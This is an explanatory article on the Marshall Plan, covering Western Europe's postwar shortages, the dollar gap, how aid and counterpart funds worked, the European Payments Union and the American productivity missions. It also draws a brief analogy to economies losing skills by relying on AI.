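# The Marshall Plan's productivity missions and Europe's reliance on an outside economy

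## What did Western Europe lack in 1947, and what was the Marshall Plan?

The Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program (ERP), was an American aid programme that sent about $13 billion, in the dollars of the time, to Western Europe between 1948 and 1952. Most of the money paid for food, fuel, raw materials and machinery. Less than half of one percent went on technical assistance, which supplied knowledge. American experts travelled to Europe, and teams of European managers, engineers and workers, known as productivity missions, spent several weeks studying US factories and then reported back. The aim was to raise labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* cites an estimate by a Senate staff member of the period that a Renault took four times as many hours of labour to build as a Chevrolet.

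The United States could supply both goods and knowledge because its production had grown during the war while Europe's collapsed. It was Western Europe's external reservoir, meaning an economy outside the damaged area that still has goods, credit, skilled people and working plants to draw on. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because most economies may hand their skilled work to AI at about the same time and stop practising it themselves. If the AI then failed, there might be no outside economy that had kept the skills the others needed.

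### Output, food and coal

Sixteen countries joined the plan, along with western Germany, which was then under Allied occupation. Together they had about 270 million people. Before the war they had owned nearly two-thirds of the world's merchant shipping and accounted for nearly half of world trade, according to the Committee of European Economic Co-operation's *General Report* (1947), in which the sixteen governments set out what the area needed for recovery.

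Western Europe's industry revived quickly at first. Production had fallen to between 30 and 40 percent of its pre-war level in Belgium, France and the Netherlands, and to 20 percent in Italy. By the end of 1946 it had recovered to between 85 and 95 percent in the first three countries and 60 percent in Italy, while Britain had regained its pre-war output. An exceptionally hard winter then set production back. De Long and Eichengreen (1991) estimate in *The Marshall Plan* that a lack of coal closed perhaps a fifth of the British industry that ran on coal or electricity in February 1947. Most countries had made up the lost output by the middle of the year.

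Estimates of how far output still fell short in 1947 differ. The United Nations' *Salient Features of the World Economic Situation 1945-47* (1948) puts industrial production in the second quarter of that year at 100 percent of its 1937 level in France, 90 percent in the Netherlands, 87 percent in Belgium and 118 percent in Norway. Italy had reached 64 percent of its 1939 level, and the American and British zones of Germany only 48 and 34 percent of their 1936 levels. De Long and Eichengreen give a much gloomier estimate for Western Europe as a whole, at 60 percent of the pre-war norm in 1946 and 70 percent in 1947.

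Germany probably accounts for most of the difference, because including it makes the average far worse than the figures for most of the other countries. In steel, for example, the sixteen countries' output rose from 24.7 million tons in 1938 to 26.7 million in 1947, while western Germany's fell from 20.8 million tons to 3.6 million. Their combined output was therefore a third lower than before the war.

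The German collapse also hurt neighbouring countries, which had relied on the Ruhr for coal and for the coke that feeds blast furnaces. Coal output across the whole area fell from 552 million tons in 1938 to 439 million in 1947. Nearly two-thirds of that loss was in the merged American and British zones of Germany, where trained miners were scarce and food and housing were very short. Output in Britain, normally a coal exporter, fell by 32 million tons. The sixteen countries together wanted 60,000 qualified miners but could find none to recruit. The region had normally met its own coal needs, but it planned to import 41 million tons of solid fuel from across the Atlantic in 1948.

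The food shortage was worse. Western Europe had grown 34 million tons of bread grains a year in the mid-1930s. It harvested 28.3 million for 1946-47 and, after frost and drought, only 21.4 million for 1947-48. France, the largest producer along with Italy, brought in well under half of its usual crop. Meat output was about two-thirds of the pre-war level, while the population had grown by some twenty million despite the war dead. Part of the harvest never reached the towns because money bought so little that farmers preferred to eat or barter their crops.

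### The dollar gap

The obvious remedy was to buy abroad, as Western Europe had always done. In 1938 the region bought $1.45 billion more in goods from the American continent than it sold there. It covered the gap without a crisis, using income from shipping, interest and dividends from foreign investments, and the proceeds of rubber and tin that its Asian colonies sold to the United States. A country could generally use a surplus in one part of the world to settle a deficit in another, because it could exchange the currencies.

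The war disrupted this arrangement in several ways. Governments had sold overseas investments to pay for the fighting, and enemy action had sunk much of the merchant fleet. The Committee of European Economic Co-operation estimated the lost income from shipping and investments at $1.5 billion a year. The terms of trade had also worsened: food and raw materials had risen in price much faster than the manufactures that Europe sold, so each shipload of exports paid for fewer imports. Eastern Europe and South-East Asia, themselves devastated, had stopped sending most of the grain, timber, sugar and oilseeds they used to supply. About a quarter of what Western Europe required from the American continent in 1948 was to replace those supplies. Few currencies were now convertible, so sales to neighbours or to most of the world outside the Americas no longer brought in dollars.

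De Long and Eichengreen combine some of these losses in a single estimate: in 1947-48 Europe could pay for only 40 percent of the imports it could afford in 1938. Suppose that in 1938 the region could buy 100 units of imports, about 30 with income from abroad that later disappeared and 70 with exports. By 1947-48 export volumes were 10 percent lower and each unit exported bought 32 percent less, so exports could pay for about 43 units (70 × 0.90 × 0.68), close to the published figure. The committee's accounts for 1938 suggest that foreign income had covered closer to a quarter of imports, which would raise the result to about 47, still less than half the 1938 level.

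That is a measure of what Europe could earn, and actual imports were a good deal higher. The United Nations found that by mid-1947 France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were importing between 120 and 150 percent of their pre-war volumes. Savings and American money covered the difference. Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan*, counts $13 billion of American aid between July 1945 and the end of 1947, about as much as the plan itself would deliver over a longer period. De Long and Eichengreen's estimate is lower, at about $4 billion a year, but it also roughly matches the later pace of aid. So output had recovered a long way, with American help, before the first Marshall shipment sailed, and fast growth after 1948 cannot by itself show what the plan achieved. Showing that requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without one condition, such as the aid.

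By the summer of 1947, Western Europe was running out of dollars to pay for American imports. This shortage, known as the dollar gap, had been growing because of the recovery itself. Busier factories used more imported cotton, metals and fuel, while households and builders at home took much of what they made, so exports lagged. Britain had received a US credit of $3.75 billion in July 1946 and expected it to last until 1949 or 1950, but only $400 million remained in September 1947. The credit's terms required Britain to let foreigners change newly earned sterling into dollars. Britain did so fully in July 1947, faced a rush of conversions, and ended convertibility in August. Later that month France suspended all dollar imports except cereals, coal and similar essentials, and in early September Italy stopped buying even coal and oil.

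Private lenders were unlikely to fill the gap. American investors remembered their losses on the large loans they had made to Europe after the First World War, and strong communist parties in France and Italy discouraged them from trying again. Europe also could not quickly export enough to close the gap. It needed imported materials to make the exports, and its coal and steel were wanted at home. Selling much more abroad might also have pushed export prices down further. For 1948, the Committee of European Economic Co-operation expected the region to import $9.2 billion of goods from the American continent and to sell $2.2 billion there. With shipping, other services and the deficits of the colonies added, the expected shortfall came to about $8 billion, so countries could have working factories but lack the supplies to run them.

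### How the plan came about and who ran it

George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, proposed a programme of aid in a speech at Harvard University on 5 June 1947. He named no sum, but said that European governments should first agree among themselves on what they needed and what each would do. The United States would then support a joint programme as far as it practically could. The British and French foreign ministers took up the offer and discussed it with the Soviet Union, which refused to take part and pressured its Eastern European satellites into staying out too. The sixteen remaining governments met in Paris on 12 July, and by late September their committee had produced a four-year programme. The committee forecast a deficit with the American continent of $22.4 billion for 1948 to 1951, and expected loans and private investment to cover part of it.

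President Truman, a Democrat, needed the votes of a Republican Congress in an election year. Some countries could not wait for the full programme, so Congress first approved $522 million of interim aid to carry France, Italy and Austria through the winter. Truman signed it on 17 December 1947 and two days later asked Congress for about $17 billion over four and a quarter years. Crafts judges that Congress would never have backed so large a programme without the Cold War, and the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 secured the large majority. The Senate passed the bill by 69 votes to 17 and the House of Representatives by 329 to 74, and it became law on 3 April 1948. Congress kept control of the money by authorising it one year at a time.

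A new agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), ran the plan until 1951, when a successor absorbed its work. Paul Hoffman, the president of the car maker Studebaker, headed it from Washington. It had a regional office of about 600 people in Paris and a resident mission in each recipient country. The European governments set up the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), through which they coordinated their recovery plans and recommended how the ECA should divide the aid. They quarrelled over the shares, especially as the total shrank each year. More than 90 percent of the aid took the form of grants, because dollar loans would have worsened the dollar shortage that the plan was meant to close.

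### Who received how much

The table shows the aid to the main recipients in the dollars of the time, from the Congressional Research Service, and its average size relative to their economies, from Crafts. The two columns cover slightly different periods, because Crafts' shares are based on aid up to 1951. His dollar amounts for that period are mostly somewhat lower than those in the table.

| Recipient | Aid, April 1948 to June 1952 ($ million) | Aid as a share of GDP, 1948 to 1951 (percent) |
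|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,190 | 1.8 |
| France | 2,714 | 2.2 |
| Italy | 1,509 | 2.3 |
| West Germany | 1,391 | 1.5 |
| Netherlands | 1,084 | 4.0 |
| Greece | 707 | no figure |
| Austria | 678 | 5.7 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 559 | 2.2 |
| Denmark | 273 | 2.2 |
| Norway | 255 | 2.5 |
| All recipients, including smaller ones | 13,326 | about 2 on average |

Britain and France received 44 percent of the total between them, although neither had suffered the worst destruction. The ECA allocated aid according to each country's dollar deficit, and in the estimates for 1948 Britain had the largest, at $2.6 billion, followed by France at $1.8 billion. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl describes a school of research that interprets their large shares as a way to buy political support, but the deficits are a simpler explanation. West Germany received less than its deficit would suggest,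 but it also drew on a separate American programme for occupied areas, which gave it more than the Marshall Plan did while both were running. Relative to the size of the economy, aid was largest in Austria and the Netherlands.

Totals for the plan range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on the closing date and whether they include related programmes. Much larger figures come from restating the same aid at later prices. The Congressional Research Service equates its total of $13.3 billion with $143 billion in 2017 dollars, and Ritschl gives about $100 billion at 2003 prices. A figure of $130 billion given without a price year is therefore in recent dollars, and is about ten times what the United States paid out at the time.

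## How did American goods and credit reach European factories?

Most Marshall Plan aid reached Europe as goods, not money. Europe lacked the dollars to buy these imports, so the ECA paid the American suppliers. The European firms that received the goods then paid their own governments in francs, lire or pounds. The governments put this money into special accounts, called counterpart funds, and could spend it at home once the ECA agreed.

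### One shipment of cotton

A hypothetical French spinning mill needs $100,000 of American raw cotton for the quarter beginning on 1 July. *The Role and Effect of the Economic Cooperation Administration Counterpart Funds* (Sliger, 1950) describes the procedure for obtaining it, based on ECA documents.

The mill asks the French government for the cotton, and the government has to fit the request into a national programme. In early March, four months before the quarter opens, the ECA sets a dollar allotment for France as an instalment of the year's aid. Within a month France applies to the ECA's mission in Paris and to Washington to divide the allotment between cotton, coal, wheat and its other needs. In early May, ECA staff in Washington decide how much to allow for each commodity and issue procurement authorisations. Each authorisation states a sum, a quarter and the area of the world where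 the buyer may spend the money. The March allotment is only a planning figure, and the ECA commits its money through the authorisations.

The French government then passes on part of its cotton authorisation to the mill's importer, who finds an American merchant and agrees a price. The ECA financed purchases but did no buying itself. The US Congress had told it, in the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948*, to use private trade as far as possible. To assure the merchant of payment, the ECA could issue a letter of commitment, a binding promise of US government money. An American bank could then pay the merchant in dollars after seeing the contract and invoices.

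Congress also protected American interests. At least half the tonnage bought in the United States had to travel on American ships, if they were available at market rates. About 7 percent of all aid was spent on American shipping, which De Long and Eichengreen note was more expensive than its competitors. Buyers generally had to get surplus farm goods from the United States, and the Secretary of Agriculture could cover up to half the price. But because oil supplies were short, buyers had to get oil from outside the United States wherever practicable.

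When the cotton arrives, the mill pays the market price for it in francs. At 350 francs to the dollar, the rate in the early 1950s, the French government must deposit 35 million francs in its counterpart fund. If the cotton sells for only 33 million in France, the treasury adds the other 2 million. The deposit is due once the ECA reports that it has spent the dollars, which may be long after the authorisation. Since the mill has paid for its cotton, the gift goes to France as a whole, which has gained the cotton without spending any dollars and still has the francs.

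The United States can use 5 percent of those 35 million francs, or 1.75 million, for its own needs. The other 33.25 million belong to France, but it needs approval to spend them. If France wants to put them towards a dam, it first discusses the proposal with the ECA mission, which sends a recommendation to the ECA's regional office. The proposal then goes to Washington, where the ECA consults a council of senior US financial officials before the ECA's head decides. If he agrees, France withdraws the francs and pays its builders.

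Machine tools could reach factories by the same route. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Examples of Marshall Plan Aid* lists funds for Ford's British company to replace the tools it needed to make cars, trucks and tractors for export. Those exports would earn foreign currency.

### What the aid paid for

Cotton is the more typical example because machines were a small part of the aid. The table shows Crafts' percentage breakdown of each country's aid from 1948 to 1951. Columns may not add to 100 because of rounding.

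| Type of aid | France | West Germany | Italy | United Kingdom | Other countries | All recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, animal feed and fertiliser | 10 | 43 | 17 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Oil and coal | 23 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Raw cotton | 14 | 19 | 25 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Other raw materials | 13 | 15 | 6 | 25 | 13 | 15 |
| Machinery and vehicles | 17 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Freight, tobacco, payments between European countries and other items | 22 | 17 | 22 | 16 | 28 | 23 |

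Machinery and vehicles made up 12 percent of the total. De Long and Eichengreen's figure of 17 percent overstates the share of capital goods because it includes miscellaneous items. Applying Crafts' percentages to his aid totals gives about $415 million of machinery and vehicles for France, $200 million for Italy, $170 million for Britain and $40 million for West Germany. Britain received more tobacco than machinery. Germany had traditionally exported machinery and its most urgent need was food, which helps explain its low figure.

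Fuel and raw materials came to 39 percent. They were useful only to a country that already had mills, furnaces and people who could run them, but there a small shipment could matter a great deal. De Long and Eichengreen quote a popular history by Charles Mee, in which deliveries of carbon black, a powder used in making rubber, reopened Europe's largest tyre plant in Birmingham and put 10,000 people back to work. They quote it as part of a "folk image" that gives the plan too much credit. The story shows that a shortage of one material can idle a factory, but not how common such cases were by 1948.

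The mix of aid changed as harvests improved. According to the Congressional Research Service, food and related goods fell from about half of the aid in early 1948 to 27 percent in 1949, while raw materials and machinery rose from 20 percent to about half. In the later years the ECA also helped finance large projects that needed foreign equipment. By June 1951 it had approved 139 of them, including at least 27 in electric power and 32 in iron and steel. The ECA supplied $565 million, a quarter of their total cost of $2.25 billion, and local capital covered much of the rest.

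Even a modest number of machines made a large difference in a country that had few. According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Implementing the Marshall Plan*, Greece had only 420 working tractors at the end of the war and imported more than 5,000 between 1947 and 1951.

The shipping lists probably understate how much the aid helped Europe re-equip. If the ECA paid for wheat that France would have bought anyway, France could spend its own scarce dollars on machines. Conversely, aid could pay for a machine that the country would have bought anyway. Economists estimating the aid's effect on output therefore look at total investment as well as the shipping lists.

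### How governments used the counterpart funds

The counterpart funds were large, at about $8.6 billion by the end of 1951, but they brought no extra goods into a country. In the example, the cotton added to France's resources, while the 35 million francs were already there. Depositing the francs took spending power out of the economy, and releasing them put it back. De Long and Eichengreen write that each dollar of aid gave the United States control over two dollars' worth of resources. This fairly describes American control, but only the dollar of aid added to what Europe had.

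Sliger explains how a government could use the money against inflation, which was a serious problem in much of Europe. The simplest way was to leave it in the account, where nobody could spend it. The government could also repay its debt to its central bank, which cancelled the money permanently. Repaying private lenders would not have worked, because they could have spent what they received. Investing the money in production was riskier, because it put the money back into circulation at once, while the extra goods that would hold prices down came later, and only if the project succeeded.

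The table shows the withdrawals that the American authorities approved between 1948 and 1952, in millions of dollars, again from Crafts.

| Use | France | West Germany | Italy | United Kingdom | All recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power and other energy supply | 738 | 183 | 1 | 0 | 1,026 |
| Transport and communication | 294 | 87 | 349 | 0 | 958 |
| Agriculture | 234 | 71 | 205 | 0 | 818 |
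| Manufacturing | 249 | 219 | 23 | 0 | 682 |
| Mining | 341 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 482 |
| Other production | 69 | 103 | 247 | 2 | 502 |
| Financial stability, mainly debt repayment | 171 | 0 | 0 | 1,707 | 2,583 |
| Housing and public buildings | 314 | 98 | 173 | 0 | 768 |
| Other | 291 | 158 | 46 | 54 | 834 |
| Total | 2,703 | 1,009 | 1,042 | 1,763 | 8,651 |

France, West Germany and Italy each spent between 71 and 79 percent of their money on production, but in different industries. France spent the most on power, followed by mining. Many plants in Western Europe had stood idle for lack of electricity, according to Sliger, and governments used the funds to build dams, power stations and transmission lines. West Germany spent the most on manufacturing. Italy spent a third of its fund on transport and communication, a fifth on agriculture, and almost nothing on power or manufacturing. Across all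 recipients, manufacturing received only 8 percent, so factories gained more from better supplies of power, coal and transport than from direct investment.

Britain used 97 percent of its fund to retire debt. It was already investing heavily, which tended to push prices up, and the Congressional Research Service reports that officials thought spending the fund would add to inflation. Britain still gained from the aid, because it had received the food, cotton and other goods and chose to cancel only the pounds that its people had paid for them.

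Some Americans disliked using the money to retire public debt. In April 1949 Senator Allen Ellender of Louisiana proposed banning the practice, but the Senate rejected the ban. The ECA also had doubts, and after October 1949 it stopped releasing money for debt repayment while it reviewed the policy. It must have resumed later, because the total for financial stability rose from $1.1 billion in April 1950 to $2.6 billion by 1952.

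Greece had more urgent needs. Its civil war had driven about 700,000 villagers from their homes, and Greece spent roughly half of its counterpart money on food and housing for refugees, other welfare, and work relief.

The United States spent part of its 5 percent share on the ECA's running costs in Europe and part on scarce materials for itself, such as rubber, industrial diamonds and bauxite, the ore of aluminium. By August 1951 it had committed more than $160 million for these purposes, much of it in European colonies. The projects included nickel mining in New Caledonia and bauxite mining in Jamaica.

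The governments kept the remaining 95 percent in their own currencies, and the United States did not ask them to change it into dollars. Ritschl, in *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, traces this decision to Germany's difficulty finding foreign currency for its payments abroad between the wars. A government could collect any amount of francs or marks from its own people but could not turn them into dollars without exporting more. The ECA's veto over spending gave it some influence over how governments ran their economies.

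### Grants, loans and the aid before 1948

Dollar loans raised the same difficulty, because both interest and principal were due in dollars. A $1 million loan at the ECA's usual rate of 2.5 percent cost the borrower $25,000 a year in interest from 1952. Repayment of the principal had to begin by 1956 and could last until the end of 1983. Congress had set aside $1 billion of the first year's money for loans and investment guarantees, but in 1949 it provided only $150 million more for loans. In total, the ECA lent about $1.1 billion and gave away $11.7 billion.

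The ECA decided between a grant and a loan by asking whether the country could repay without harming its recovery. Marshall had told Congress that grants should pay for food, fuel, fertiliser, essential raw materials and urgent repairs where the need was clear and repayment unlikely. Loans went through the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, and could pay for equipment. Some Italian firms used them to buy American machines. A country made no counterpart deposit for a loan, because it had promised to repay the dollars.

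The ECA also tried to attract private American money by guaranteeing that investors could convert their returns into dollars. The lift maker Otis used such a guarantee when it helped modernise British factories. Few companies followed, and by June 1952 the scheme covered 38 industrial investments worth $31.4 million.

Europe had depended on American grants and loans well before the plan. De Long and Eichengreen calculate that in 1946-47 it imported $11.2 billion of goods a year, while American loans and grants came to $4.9 billion a year, or 44 percent of the import bill. Europe covered the rest of its deficit by running down its foreign assets by $1.8 billion a year. In 1919-20, after the First World War, American loans and grants had been worth only $2.8 billion a year at the same prices.

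This earlier help came through several programmes. The United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), founded in 1943, supplied food, clothing, fuel, medicine, fertiliser and simple farm tools. The programme for occupied areas paid for food, oil and fertiliser in Germany, and in May 1947 Congress approved up to $350 million for relief in countries devastated by the war. Other help included the British credit of 1946 and the interim aid of December 1947.

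The Marshall Plan's main advantage over earlier aid was better organisation; the yearly amount did not rise. It combined rival schemes under one agency and gave governments some idea of what aid to expect over several years, although Congress still voted the money annually. Under UNRRA, aid could stop at any time, and De Long and Eichengreen describe each further quarter of it as a windfall.

The counterpart funds also grew out of these earlier schemes. American officials discussed the idea in 1940 while planning wartime aid to Britain. UNRRA later asked governments that could not pay in foreign currency to set aside what they earned by selling its supplies. But the governments spent the money immediately, so it did nothing to reduce inflation. The relief programme of May 1947 required special accounts and American approval, but officials struggled to find out how much of the aid governments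 had sold and how much they had given away. In 1948 Congress therefore required a deposit equal to the full value of each grant, whatever the goods had sold for.

### Trade without dollars

Because few currencies were convertible, European countries also struggled to pay each other. A country that sold more to a neighbour than it bought piled up the neighbour's currency, which it could not spend elsewhere. Governments therefore tried to balance their trade with each partner separately, which limited trade in each direction to what the weaker exporter could sell to the other.

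Suppose that each month France wants to sell goods worth $50 million to Italy and buy $30 million in return. Italy wants to sell $50 million to the Netherlands and buy $30 million. The Netherlands wants to sell $50 million to France and buy $30 million. Total trade would be $240 million. If trade between each pair of countries has to balance, no country can sell more than $30 million to another, and total trade falls by a quarter to $180 million, even though each country's total sales would have matched its total purchases.

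The first remedy, in October 1948, was a payments agreement among the recipients under which a country received some of its American aid only if it gave an equal amount of help to another member. Belgium, for instance, might receive $10 million of American goods on condition that it let the Netherlands have $10 million of Belgian steel. The $10 million of aid would thus pay for both the American goods and the steel, and the Netherlands would deposit the same value in guilders in its own counterpart fund. Crafts puts this conditional aid at about $1.5 billion.

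The European Payments Union (EPU), which began in 1950, was a more general solution. Members reported their surpluses and deficits to the union, which combined them into a single balance for each country. In the example, Italy owes France $20 million and France owes the Netherlands $20 million, so France's balance is zero. The other two countries' balances are also zero, so all $240 million of trade can go ahead without any dollars changing hands.

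Balances would rarely cancel exactly. If Italy bought $60 million from France instead of $50 million, it would owe the union $10 million and the union would owe France the same amount. The EPU gave countries in Italy's position a line of credit, assuming they would earn the money back later. But some members might stay in debt for years, leaving others to supply goods and wait for payment.

According to Crafts, the United States put $350 million of Marshall aid into the union and so acted as its main long-term creditor. Cancelling debts needed no American money, but the dollars made the credit safer, which made it easier for countries with surpluses to join.

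By the time the union closed in 1958, trade between Western European countries was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Trade would have grown anyway as output recovered, so this figure alone does not measure the union's effect. Crafts cites a study in which Eichengreen compared actual trade with the trade predicted from the sizes of the economies and the distances between them, and found that the union made a large difference. The union also helped West Germany return to its old role as a supplier of machinery. A French or Dutch factory could buy German machines without using up its country's dollars.

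## How did a productivity mission work?

A productivity mission usually had about fifteen members from a single industry and lasted four to six weeks. After returning home, the members tried to persuade the rest of their industry to act on their report. The idea for these missions came from a survey in the summer of 1948, which suggested that American goods and credit alone would not make European factories efficient.

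### What James Silberman saw in 1948

James Silberman headed the division of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that studied productivity and new technology. Its staff visited about 3,000 American factories a year and received Europeans who wanted to know why American workers produced so much more. One visitor was Laszlo Rostas, a statistician at the British Board of Trade, who had calculated that American productivity grew almost three times as fast as British or German productivity between 1900 and 1935. Silberman feared that Marshall aid would prop up inefficient factories, and in late May 1948 he began a six-week tour to see for himself.

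He visited 35 factories in Britain (Gottwald, 1999, *The Anglo-American Council on Productivity*) and 16 in France (Wasser and Dolfman, 2005, *BLS and the Marshall Plan*). Most of the British mass-production plants used between 50 and 400 percent more labour per unit than American ones. Many still drove their machines with belts from a single central motor. Few had fork-lift trucks, powered hand tools or jigs, which hold a part in place and guide the tool. In small-batch work, however, he found little difference between Britain and the United States.

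Silberman blamed management more than war damage. The British plants were in much the same condition as American ones, but their managers had bought general-purpose machines even where output was large enough for specialised ones. They also paid less attention to the order of operations and the flow of materials. He concluded that if such managers received money for new equipment, they would buy more of the same kind and lock in the old methods for years.

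Silberman toured only a few dozen plants, which he chose with the Board of Trade's help, so he could not measure British industry precisely. He also overstated his case in conversation. He told officials that the worst American plants were more efficient than the best British one, but his written report said that about half a dozen of the British plants came close to American speeds. Still, several officials checked his examples and found them sound, and Rostas's statistics were consistent with his findings. His view that American-owned factories in Britain did no better than the rest remains in dispute, because a later study by J. M. Dunning suggests that they were more productive.

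Silberman doubted that courses and written studies could close the gap, because it came from many small differences that worked together. Much of what American managers knew was tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. He therefore wanted Europeans to watch American factories at work, and to come in groups so that nobody had to argue for changes alone. In a 1991 interview, Silberman (2020) said he had wanted the visits to reach every British and French factory with fifty or more workers.

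His findings alarmed British officials, who expected hostile members of Congress to use them to justify cutting aid. In July 1948 Paul Hoffman, the head of the ECA, met Sir Stafford Cripps, the British finance minister, in Paris. They agreed to set up a joint council of employers and trade unionists, the Anglo-American Council on Productivity (AACP), which organised the British missions until 1952. Silberman later claimed that Hoffman had stopped aid to Britain until Cripps gave way. This claim is hearsay, and the interview it comes from also mistakenly places Hoffman at Chrysler instead of Studebaker. The British records that Gottwald cites show that fear of losing the aid was reason enough for Britain to agree.

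### Choosing and preparing a team

The British footwear mission is a useful example because the industry already had American machines. Its main supplier was an offshoot of a Boston company, and most factories leased their equipment, which made it easier to update. British manufacturers also visited American suppliers regularly. Yet they produced only half as many shoes per hour of labour as American factories.

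A mission began when an industry's trade association applied to the AACP. The association, the employers and the union then formed a committee to nominate about fifteen managers, technicians and shop-floor workers. The footwear industry chose ten people from management and seven from the unions. The cotton spinners looked for impartial observers with strong technical skills who would stay in the industry for another ten to fifteen years. The ECA covered the dollar costs of the visits.

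The choice of members could cause trouble. The United States refused to admit communists, and some unions complained that employers were picking people who would write a favourable report. In steel founding, which sent the first team in March 1949, the foundry workers' union proposed its own candidates. The employers rejected them, arguing that those who paid for the trip should choose who went, and the union published a rival report. Other industries, including the makers of cranes, printing machinery and chocolate, were not interested and decided against sending a team.

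Before leaving for the United States, team members toured factories in their own industry, which spread some knowledge within Europe. The non-ferrous metals team spent a month visiting twenty British factories. The meat-packing team was surprised that firms let competitors in, which was new in their trade. In France, where factories guarded their methods closely, most team members saw each other's plants for the first time.

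The teams also decided what to look for. The letterpress printers drew up a 250-item questionnaire. The footwear team prepared forms for recording what it saw and sent its hosts a brochure with each member's photograph and special interests.

### Choosing the American factories

The American organisers needed about three months to arrange a tour. They planned to include plants of average efficiency as well as very efficient ones, all with products and processes similar to the visitors' own. According to *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023), they also looked for factories of a size that European firms could reach within ten years. A shoe manufacturer with a small national market could learn more from a plant of that size than from the largest in the industry.

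American firms were asked to help possible competitors, and many hesitated at first because they did not understand the purpose of the visits. A committee of business and union leaders persuaded enough of them to take part. The United States still turned down proposed teams from the dyestuffs and chemical industries, though a British heavy chemicals team eventually published a report in January 1953. Some hosts showed visitors their current methods but kept back their latest developments.

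It is hard to tell how common these fears were. An American official wrote in 1954 that surprisingly few of the hundreds of businessmen involved had objected, as Boel (2003) reports in *The European Productivity Agency and Transatlantic Relations, 1953-1961*. Another historian, Jacqueline McGlade, found more signs of reluctance. Opposition grew in the late 1950s, when European firms had become stronger competitors.

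### A typical week

In a typical week, a team spent three days in factories and three days travelling and writing, with one day off. Over six weeks it visited eighteen plants, the usual number for a British team. An American project manager and a secretary travelled with the team, and teams that did not speak English also had an interpreter.

The pace was exhausting. The British coal team worked on 40 of its 44 days in the United States, often from before dawn until late at night. It covered about 5,000 miles and visited twelve mines, two coal-cleaning plants and four equipment factories. The members had little time to think about what they had seen until the voyage home.

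The footwear team spent one day at each factory. They walked through the whole plant together, then split up to study departments, and met the senior executive at the end of the day. Between factories they attended a national shoe fair in Chicago and lectures in St Louis and Boston on subjects such as cost control, personnel and design. Teams wrote down how a plant arranged its machines, how materials moved between them, how much each workstation produced and how long machines stood idle. They also collected photographs, blueprints and training films.

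The visitors already knew how to make shoes or mine coal, so they could quickly see what the Americans did differently. Gottwald thinks most teams probably knew the main reasons for the American lead before they set out. If so, the visits mattered partly because managers and workers saw the evidence together. Sir Norman Kipping, who led the main British employers' federation and had been furious about Silberman's survey, later said the reports owed their impact to the teams including both managers and workers.

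### Writing the report and spreading it

The team leader usually drafted the report, and the other members had to agree to it. The footwear team's report was 190 pages long and gave 55 reasons for the American lead and 31 recommendations. It included factory layouts, union agreements and systems for grading jobs. The team warned that American materials, equipment and methods would not produce American results unless managers and workers also changed their attitudes. Like many other teams, it advised firms to make fewer kinds of product and plan production more carefully.

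Some teams came under pressure to soften their conclusions. Members told a newspaper that their trade associations had asked them to tone down reports, and trade unionists who wrote frankly about labour problems got a cold reception from their unions. The engine-makers' team refused an AACP official's offer to write its report from the members' notes.

The AACP promoted each report by holding press conferences, sending a free copy to every firm in the industry and asking team members to speak at meetings for up to two years. The cotton-spinning team addressed 3,250 leading figures in its industry at forty meetings and distributed 50,000 copies of a popular version of its report. Even so, many British firms did not act on the advice.

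By the middle of 1952, the AACP had sent 66 teams with 956 members to nearly 2,000 American workplaces. Forty-seven of the teams each represented a single industry. The other nineteen studied subjects that concerned many industries, such as accounting, supervisor training and materials handling.

### Reports, training and visiting experts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also wrote factory performance reports, which let a European manager compare a plant with a similar American one without travelling. Its staff used an American firm's cost accounts to calculate labour hours per unit for the whole plant, each department and each important operation. They then described the equipment, layout and how the firm scheduled work.

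Suppose a French factory needs 120 minutes of labour to make a pair of shoes, and a similar American factory needs 60. The French manager can't tell from these totals why his factory takes longer. But if the American plant spends 10 minutes on cutting, 25 on stitching and 25 on finishing, while the French one spends 12, 28 and 80, nearly all the extra time is in finishing. The manager can then read how the Americans equip and organise that department.

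The reports were for manufacturers who already knew the techniques of their industry. The introduction stated that the reports would not teach a novice to set up or run a factory. The Bureau had produced only about 48 reports by 1957, so many firms would not have found a close match.

Another source of knowledge was Training Within Industry (TWI), a method that the US government had developed during the war to train supervisors in factories with military contracts. It had three modules:

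- Job Instruction taught supervisors to set standard procedures for each operation.
- Job Relations taught them to manage and motivate workers.
- Job Methods taught them to improve the way their department already worked.

Giorcelli writes that European managers learned methods based on TWI during their visits to the United States. This was probably truer of the later trips designed for managers than of the British missions, which consisted mainly of factory tours, conferences and lectures. Some firms could also borrow money to buy American machines. In Italy, researchers can compare the effects of the training with those of the machines.

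American experts also travelled to Europe, where they lectured on raising productivity and worked with national organisations that promoted it. In September 1949 the Americans offered Britain a nine-point programme that included production experts for individual factories, answers to technical questions by post, digests of American journals and sample products to study. British officials were defensive and took the offer of productivity statistics as another criticism of their manufacturers.

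Boel counts 800 American experts sent to Europe by August 1952. Wasser and Dolfman quote an official figure of nearly 15,000 by March 1957, which looks too high. It would mean the number of experts had grown nearly nineteenfold in less than five years, while the number of European visitors had not quite tripled.

### National productivity centres

The AACP served only Britain, so the Americans urged other countries to set up bodies of their own. These national productivity centres brought together government, employers and trade unions, and coordinated each country's productivity work, including the visits. Silberman toured Europe in 1950 to promote them, and that March the OEEC's council recommended that every member create one. Eleven countries had done so by the end of 1952.

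Giorcelli says that every country except Britain took up the campaign with great enthusiasm. Boel, who used the archives of ten governments, more convincingly describes reluctance in several countries. In September 1949 Hoffman complained to French ministers that their programme looked impressive on paper but had achieved almost nothing. By then France had sent one mission and Britain eighteen. A Dutch working group at first refused to become a productivity centre because it thought the task too large. Italy also delayed.

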